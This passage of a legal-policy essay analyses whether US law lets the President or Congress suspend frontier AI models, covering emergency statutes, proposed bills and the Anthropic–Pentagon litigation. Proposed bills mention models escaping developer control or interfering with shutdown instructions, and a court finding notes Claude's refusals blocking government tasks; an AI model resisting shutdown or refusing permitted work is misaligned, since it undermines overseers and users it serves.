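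Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues more broadly that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production and secure supplies. Truman used it to equip the army for the Korean War, and Trump used it to get ventilators made during the pandemic. On this view, Biden exceeded the Act in 2023 when he required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Bullock and colleagues disagree, arguing that safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product and that the Act lets the President demand information at his discretion.

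They may be right about collecting information, but their argument does not extend to a halt. Biden relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which concerns records and industry surveys, and a company that hands over its test results can still sell its model. Ball and Frazier doubt that Title VII could even force a company to hand over the model itself. Mehra's history therefore weakens the case for the test order more than the case for Biden's reporting rules. Presidents have used the Act many times to get more of something, sometimes by diverting goods from civilians, but the purpose of the test order would be to reduce supply.

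The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an extension to 30 September 2026. A few provisions are permanent, but the allocation power is not. The renewal bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Trump has continued to use the Act as though it were still in force. On 22 October he invoked it to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported the same day that money under the Act was going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Both uses fit Mehra's description, since they pay for more production.

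### Slower tools

Bullock and colleagues also discuss powers that could remove a particular model from the market without a presidential proclamation. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and in several settlements it has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. If a developer released a model without reasonable safeguards and criminals used it to defraud people, the Commission might call the release an unfair practice.

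That would be a real halt for one company, but the Commission would need evidence about that company's conduct and would have to settle or win its case. Bullock and colleagues thought the Commission was unlikely to build a licensing system this way. The President could act faster by attaching safety conditions to federal contracts. A company could avoid those conditions by giving up government work, unless the government also forbade its other contractors to deal with that company.

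### Acting without a statute

If no statute applies, the President might claim a constitutional power to act in a sudden emergency. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports even though he had ordered it before Congress authorised it. The Court reasoned that a President must meet an attack without waiting for legislation. If someone were using a model to shut down hospitals, the President could probably order the military to disable the servers involved.

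The test order goes well beyond stopping an attack, because it would apply to models that no one had yet misused and would last as long as the President liked. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court held that Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. An AI halt might be even harder to defend, because Congress has already decided when a President may close communication facilities or block transactions in an emergency. A President who ignored those conditions would be acting against the implied will of Congress, and Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* says presidential power is weakest in that situation. In the tariff case, the government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. That concession does not cover AI, but regulating business inside the country is also a job for Congress.

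A halt without legal authority could still work for a while. Anthropic turned off two models within hours of receiving Commerce's letter and never challenged it in court. A court could quickly block the test order if a company sued, but companies that depend on government contracts or goodwill may prefer to comply and negotiate.

| Source of power | Trigger | What the President may do | Best argument for the test order | Main weakness |
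|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 212(f) | Finding that entry would be detrimental | Suspend the entry of aliens | None that fits the text | Software is not an alien |
| Section 706, wire | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Close wire communication facilities | Data centres send and receive text by cable | Their main job is computing |
| Section 706, radio | Any proclaimed national emergency | Close radio stations and some navigation devices | Computers emit radio waves and can aid navigation | Congress was thinking of transmitters |
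| IEEPA | Emergency over a largely foreign threat | Prohibit dealings in property with a foreign interest | "Prohibit" covers a ban, and hackers abroad use the models | Domestic use; exempt information; major questions |
| Executive Order 13873 | Security risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Ban that technology | Works for some foreign models | Does not cover American models |
| Defense Production Act | Need to promote national defence | Allocate materials, services and facilities | Reserve dangerous models for defenders | Limits on civilian allocation; must be renewed |
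| Constitution alone | Sudden attack | Repel the attack | No time to wait for Congress | Does not support an open-ended halt |

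## The view that Congress should write a suspension power for AI

If no existing statute supports the test order, Congress could pass one that does. In July 2026 members of both parties proposed powers to shut down AI models, and Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for such a power. The proposals differ on how much danger should justify a shutdown and who should check the official ordering it. For now, the government relies on a review process that companies are formally free to refuse.

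### Voluntary review under the June order

Trump signed the executive order that set up this process on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. He had almost abandoned the order in May, when the White House cancelled a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks had called Trump that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could become a licensing system.

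The order lets a developer ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency runs the classified tests for this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The developer may then give officials up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the rejected draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry had pushed for 14. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) notes that agencies had until 1 August to design the details.

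Trump included a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created one anyway. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a wide launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

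Conner is more persuasive about practice than about law. Under a true licensing system, releasing a model without approval would be illegal, but OpenAI broke no known law by announcing its model. In practice, though, it had just seen Commerce force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it had no published standard to rely on if it refused. The June directive was not strictly the "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer that Conner calls it, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises and Commerce was using export law. The disclaimer therefore gives companies very little protection.

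### What the proposals would allow

Days before the directive, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules modelled on aviation safety. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release after outside testers had assessed it. The power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein remarked that the directive was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. He argued that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process".

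In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed letting the government block risky training as well as risky releases. The plan also included outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI systems that help build their successors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

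The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that, in a single incident, the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Qualifying incidents include a model helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

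The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. A model with a known dangerous ability could arguably pose such a risk on the day of its release.

The Secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order would require only a preliminary judgement and last up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

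A company could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing. But until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could not review the evidence. They could hear only claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. An order as short as the June directive could therefore end without a judge reviewing whether the facts supported it.

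The FRONTIER Act would not authorise the test order, because each order under the Act must name the company and its models. The Act would also make such orders the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have stopped Lutnick in June, because he cited a different danger, that the models would reach foreign military intelligence.

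*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, objects that the government would learn a lot but could act only on very large events. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could not suspend the model for that reason alone.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a different bill in the House on the same day, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down and unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date.

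In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the sponsors complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic and present their bill as a remedy. The bill probably would not have covered that case. The Secretary could act only after an incident, and the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which fairly describes how Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak. The bill also would not support the test order, which is meant to prevent attacks that have not yet happened.

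Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have called for AI legislation. The president could still veto any bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes this will push Congress towards lighter regulation.

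### The case against a standing power

A President who can halt dangerous models can also use that power to punish a company he dislikes. After the June directive, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any administration could now use the same tool against any lab "that becomes inconvenient". The left-leaning Center for American Progress also fears that a President might hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or let his own party use a new model before an election.

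These examples are hypothetical, but Trump had already used Section 212(f) against a single university. His administration has also stretched other broad findings. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) describes how agencies departed sharply from past practice by using a declared energy emergency to speed up environmental reviews and keep coal and gas plants open past their planned retirement. A broad AI statute could make such uses harder to challenge. Anthropic could at least have argued that export law did not cover access to its models. That argument would not be available if Congress expressly gave the President power over access.

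R Street also thinks sudden shutdowns will drive foreign customers away from American AI, because other countries will see they could lose access overnight and will build their own models. Customers would leave largely because the shutdowns are unpredictable, and R Street itself wants rules that are "durable and predictable". Its argument is therefore strong against a power as loose as Section 212(f), but much weaker against one with published standards.

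Sacks objects even to mild rules. In May he worried that review would slow American companies and help China take the lead. In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford testing and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a company that helps write a standard may write one its own models can pass. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the concern about cost by requiring outside assessments only from companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

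Critics of a bill that Anthropic drafted worried about nearly the opposite, that it would protect the company from the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential version that Politico obtained in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies". It then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

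Hashim's objection applies to any statute that sets a high threshold and replaces the powers officials now improvise with. But Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without settled rules, a White House facing a serious AI cyberattack would improvise under pressure. They prefer review for that reason, though they accept that it delays releases and that secret tests let officials favor particular companies. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic less than three weeks after they published that argument.

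### Two versions of an AI clause

A version of Section 212(f) for AI, called the bare clause here, could fit in one sentence:

> Whenever the President finds that access to any AI model or class of AI models would be detrimental to the interests of the United States, the President may by proclamation suspend that access for as long as the President deems necessary, or place on it any restrictions the President deems appropriate.

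The bare clause would fully authorise the test order. It would also let a President suspend models that threaten office jobs, or demand changes to a chatbot's political answers as a condition of keeping it online. Companies could raise constitutional objections, but they would have almost no arguments based on the statute itself.

A limited clause could aim at the same danger as the test order. The casualty and damage figures below come from the FRONTIER Act, and the time limits are illustrative:

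1. The President may suspend public access to an AI model or class of models after finding in writing that access creates a serious, near-term risk of a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The finding must set out the evidence and respond to a technical assessment by testers independent of both the President and the affected companies.
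3. Before the suspension begins, each affected company must receive the finding and the assessment and have five days to fix the problem or reply.
4. If the danger cannot wait, the President may make the finding and suspend access at once, for up to 14 days, while the testers and companies complete these steps. The President may not repeat an emergency suspension on the same facts.
5. Any other suspension ends after 60 days unless the President makes a new finding on current evidence.
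6. A company may challenge any suspension in the D.C. Circuit, which must decide within ten days whether to block it. The court must set the suspension aside if substantial evidence does not support the finding.

| Addition | What it buys | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Defined danger | Rules out suspensions over jobs, trade or politics | Time to gather evidence of a particular harm; a new law for any danger left out, such as biological weapons |
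| Written finding | Gives courts and Congress reasons they can check | Hours, or perhaps a few days |
| Independent assessment | Tests the claims of both the government and the company | Days or weeks, unless the President uses the emergency route |
| Notice | Lets a company fix a fault without a shutdown | Five days, unless the President uses the emergency route |
| Expiry date | Makes the President justify a long suspension again | Nothing at first, then new work every 60 days |
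| Fast court review | Lets judges reject a weak finding | Nothing, unless the court blocks the suspension |

In a real emergency, the limited clause would be almost as fast as the bare one, because the President could switch a model off as soon as there was a written finding. Most of the delay would come after the model was off. A President could call every case an emergency, so the emergency route needs a short time limit and a ban on repeated use.

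Independent testing would be the hardest part to arrange. The government's main testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers to the President. Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether it has enough resources, noting that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. The FRONTIER Act would license private testers, but the largest developers would hire them. Two weeks might be enough to check a single jailbreak, but probably not to assess a whole class of models.

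The limited clause also has to set a standard for how closely judges examine the finding. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review the President's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act. Without a standard in the clause, a court might accept the President's view of the evidence, much as the Supreme Court did in *Trump v. Hawaii*. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by giving the power to a cabinet secretary and stating how a court should review a final order.

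These limits could have made a large difference in the June dispute. If the President had used the emergency route on 12 June, both models could still have gone offline that night, but the suspension would have ended on 26 June unless the President had completed the full process. The testers would have had to consider Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could find the same flaws. The President would have had to connect the jailbreak to an attack causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would have been difficult on the public evidence.

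Supporters of the directive could fairly call this a flaw in the clause. If officials must wait for proof of a disaster on that scale, a dangerous ability may spread before they can act. Congress could lower the threshold, but that would also make the power easier to abuse.

Congress could also give the power itself an end date, as it did with much of the Defense Production Act. Without one, a later Congress that wanted to repeal the power would need either the signature of a President who might be using it or enough votes to override a veto.

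### Whether the bare clause would be a valid delegation

The major questions doctrine would be a weak objection to either clause, since Congress would have plainly authorised a suspension. The nondelegation doctrine is a problem for the bare clause, because a court would ask whether "detrimental to the interests of the United States" gives the President an intelligible principle to follow. Section 212(f) uses the same phrase, but *Knauff* upheld broad delegation over entry partly because the Court thought the President already had some power to exclude foreigners. The President has no comparable power over American software companies.

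Government lawyers would probably rely on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Two years earlier, Congress had let President Roosevelt ban American arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He proclaimed the ban the same day. Prosecutors later charged Curtiss-Wright, an American company, with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had delegated too much power, but the Supreme Court disagreed, seven to one.

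The arms ban is in one respect a closer precedent for an AI suspension than Section 212(f), because it restricted what an American company could sell inside the United States on the basis of a President's finding. But Justice George Sutherland reasoned that Congress may give the President more discretion in foreign affairs than in purely domestic ones. Congress had also specified the war, the product and the aim, whereas the bare clause specifies only the product. *Curtiss-Wright* would be a good precedent for a law against selling AI services to a hostile army, but a poor one for cutting off ordinary American customers.

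The Court's latest major delegation case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a domestic programme in which telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission sets the payments, and the challengers said Congress had given it an unlimited power to tax. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3. Justice Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear both the policy it wanted and the limits of the power, and found that it had, because the law described who should benefit and which services could qualify, and allowed the Commission to raise only what was "sufficient" to pay for them.

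The bare clause would do badly on that test because it states no aim beyond the national interest and sets no limit on the kind of harm, the number of models or the length of a suspension. Kagan also explained that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter. A power to suspend any AI model would be close to an economy-wide power.

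The government would still have a serious defence. In 1943 the Court let the Commission license radio stations in the "public interest", which is hardly more precise than the bare clause, although the judges could look to the rest of the broadcasting law for its meaning. The bare clause also requires a finding, unlike one of the two laws the Court struck down in 1935, which let the President ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas without saying when he should do so. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined Kagan's opinion, wrote separately that the doctrine has a smaller role in national security and foreign policy, and the government would present AI suspensions as a security measure. The three dissenters, Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, wanted a stricter test for domestic laws.

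The bare clause would therefore be more vulnerable than Section 212(f), but it has a reasonable chance of surviving because the Court has long been reluctant to strike down laws on this ground. Judges who wanted to uphold it could read "interests" to mean only national security. A lawsuit would then have produced a limit that Congress could have written into the law. The limited clause should survive easily, because it specifies the danger, the scale of harm and the length of a suspension.

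## Whether deference carries over to AI companies and their users

Even if Congress gave the President a clear power to suspend AI models, judges would have to decide how closely to examine his use of it. No statute can remove the First Amendment's protection for speech or the Fifth Amendment's protection for property and fair procedure. These rights gave the challengers little help in *Trump v. Hawaii*, where most of the excluded people were foreigners abroad and the Supreme Court applied a very deferential test to the American plaintiffs' claims. Suspending AI models, by contrast, would mainly affect American companies and users. In 2026, two courts disagreed about how far to defer to national security claims against an American AI company.

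### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated this kind of surveillance. Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

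On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military.

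Hegseth's formal orders, dated 3 March, were narrower, excluding Anthropic from Pentagon systems under two procurement laws. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under one of those laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

### The August ruling for Anthropic

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

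The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Michael's memorandum linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

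Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had accepted the company's restrictions for two years while praising its work and giving it a high security clearance. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

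The government said it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly, and pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment. That history is reasonable evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but it does not explain why the punishment extended to agencies with no role in defence.

Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting, because it had shown no emergency. She found that the designation violated the statute, which was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary and required Hegseth to consider milder measures.

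The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and it did not defend the ban. Of the orders in the case, this one was most like the test order, because it restricted whom private companies could deal with in their private business.

### The September ruling for the government

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. The judges were applying the second procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress passed in 2018. Its broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function.

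Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can pose this risk without a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

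Lin had interpreted the same events differently. She found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the overseas operation. Katsas gave more weight to the Pentagon's doubts than to Anthropic's explanations. He was also less reassured by Anthropic's inability to alter an installed model, because the military will need new versions, which Anthropic also trains.

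The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It also rejected the complaint about procedure, holding that the need to act quickly allowed the hearing to come after the exclusion. Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June.

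Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, arguing that "manipulate" refers to deceptive acts because it appears beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She wrote that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
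|---|---|---|
| Orders under review | Trump's ban on agency use, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and one formal designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a second law |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the government's action | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Hearing | Required beforehand | Sufficient afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won nearly every claim | Government won 2–1 |

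Trade and policy groups have also split over the September ruling. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a military risk whatever its intentions. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for labelling a company a security threat.

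On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government had also appealed Lin's temporary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C.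 Circuit ruled.

### Buying decisions and public bans

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, and his court was not reviewing the most sweeping orders. But the judges disagreed about why the government had acted.

The government needs to be able to choose its software suppliers, so courts give it more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's. They weigh the speech against the government's need to run its own operations. Lin held that this balancing test did not apply to Anthropic's case because the government had gone far beyond ending its own contracts, and she added that Anthropic would have won even if it did apply. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

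The test order would stop a company from serving the public, whether or not the company had ever sold anything to a federal agency. So the D.C. Circuit's main answer to the speech claim, that Anthropic had refused a term its customer considered essential, would not apply.

The government could still use the September ruling to argue for deference on technical risk. Katsas relied on the Pentagon's prediction of how a model might behave, and the company was American. But the harm from the test order would be much less contained than the harm to Anthropic, which the same court described as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case.

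Lin's ruling is also limited as a precedent, because other judges do not have to follow a trial court and much of her reasoning depended on hostile public statements and a thin record. A President who published technical evidence and made no hostile statements would be much harder to accuse of retaliation.

### Whether an AI halt restricts speech

The questions people type into a model are their own speech. Americans also have a right to receive information, even from foreign senders who have no First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Court recognised the same right in *Mandel* but deferred to the government's power over immigration, and that power would not help the government defend the test order.

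Judges have been more cautious about whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. Anne Conway, a judge in Florida, said she was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company assert its users' rights to receive it. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Barrett suggested that the First Amendment might protect a company less when it leaves decisions about content to an AI system.

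The argument for protection is that people choose how a model behaves. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's design choices protected expression in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a brief for the Cato Institute. That is plausible for a company's decision to make its model refuse certain requests, but less convincing for every line of an answer that nobody at the company wrote or predicted. Lin did not have to decide the question because Anthropic's public statements were plainly speech.

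A court could also leave the question open in a case about the test order, since the users' rights would be enough for the First Amendment to apply. The government might cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution. But that law targeted conduct unrelated to books, whereas the test order would close a service because of what it can produce in response to users' words.

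In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, successfully challenged a similar ban. Trump had used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with the app, which had about 19 million users in the United States. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, in San Francisco, blocked the ban because the users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment. Many Chinese speakers had no practical substitute for the app. Beeler accepted that the government had considerable evidence about threats from China in general, but found its evidence about WeChat modest. She also noted narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices. The other rulings against Trump's 2020 bans, on TikTok, relied mainly on IEEPA's exemptions. Biden withdrew the WeChat order before an appeals court ruled on the merits.

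The government did better in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. The justices assumed that the law burdened the speech of TikTok's 170 million American users, but found it justified by the risk that China would collect those users' personal data. They deferred to the government's prediction of that risk.

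The test order would lack three features of the TikTok case. Congress had considered the danger and named the company, the law let TikTok keep operating under a new owner, and the threat came from a foreign adversary's control. The Court also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling. The decision is good authority for deferring to security predictions when a ban affects Americans' speech, but it does not show that a President could impose a ban that a company has no way to avoid.

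The test order would also cover models that people download, which raises the question of whether software is speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption programs abroad, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding. Model weights also have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because nobody can read them as an explanation of anything.

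### The level of scrutiny the test order would meet

Courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, when the government restricts speech because of its content. They usually apply intermediate scrutiny when a restriction has another purpose. The government must then show that the restriction serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Opponents of the test order could argue for strict scrutiny because the order would suspend models for the information they can provide, such as how to break into a computer. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court applied a test more demanding than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on advising foreign terrorist groups, but upheld the ban.

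The government would answer that working attack code does something as well as conveying an idea. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York used this reasoning to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It treated the program as speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A court would probably treat the test order the same way, unless the evidence suggested that the President disliked the company's politics or the views in its models' output.

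Preventing serious cyberattacks is an important interest. The government would have more trouble showing that it needed to suspend all public use, because the order would also stop people from using the models for letters, research and ordinary programming. A company could instead propose better filters or identity checks, or offer the dangerous abilities only to trusted users, and Anthropic did much of this in June.

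Intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the mildest effective measure. Officials could argue that filters had already failed, that a suspension had to come first, and that users would still have weaker models, unlike many WeChat users, who had no good substitute. These arguments are strong for suspending a particular model for a few weeks after a demonstrated failure. They would weaken as companies repaired their models, but the test order has no end date. Courts would probably uphold the order at first if the evidence was good, then find it too broad if the President refused to consider safer versions.

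Even in this case, courts would scrutinize the order much more closely than they did the 2018 travel ban. The government would have to defend the order's scope as well as its purpose, and a sentence about the national interest would not be enough.

### Whether a halt needs a prior hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure, or due process, before the government deprives someone of liberty or property. The weight of a security claim matters, but presidents have no general exemption from this requirement. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Although the law barred courts from reviewing his security findings, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before he decided.

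The same court applied similar reasoning on 18 August 2026 to Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Lin relied heavily on that decision nine days later. She explained that the government usually has to disclose its unclassified evidence first unless it can show a particular need to act quickly. She thought a hearing would have been useful in Anthropic's case because the company could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to installed models.

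In a real emergency, the government may act before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) that inspectors could shut a mine immediately if it threatened public safety, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling is consistent with that rule, although Anthropic waited until June for a final answer. A President facing an ongoing wave of AI cyberattacks would have a much stronger claim to urgency than one acting on a general fear of future misuse.

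The government could also argue that the test order needs no individual hearing because it names no company. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a challenge to Colorado's 40 per cent increase in the taxable value of all property in Denver. The Court said that when a rule affects very large numbers of people, the government cannot give each of them a hearing.

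That argument works for the decision to suspend dangerous models in general, but poorly for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, because only a handful of companies make such models and each could offer evidence about its own. Due process would therefore probably allow an immediate suspension in an emergency but require officials to hear each company's evidence soon afterwards. The test order provides no hearing before or after a suspension.

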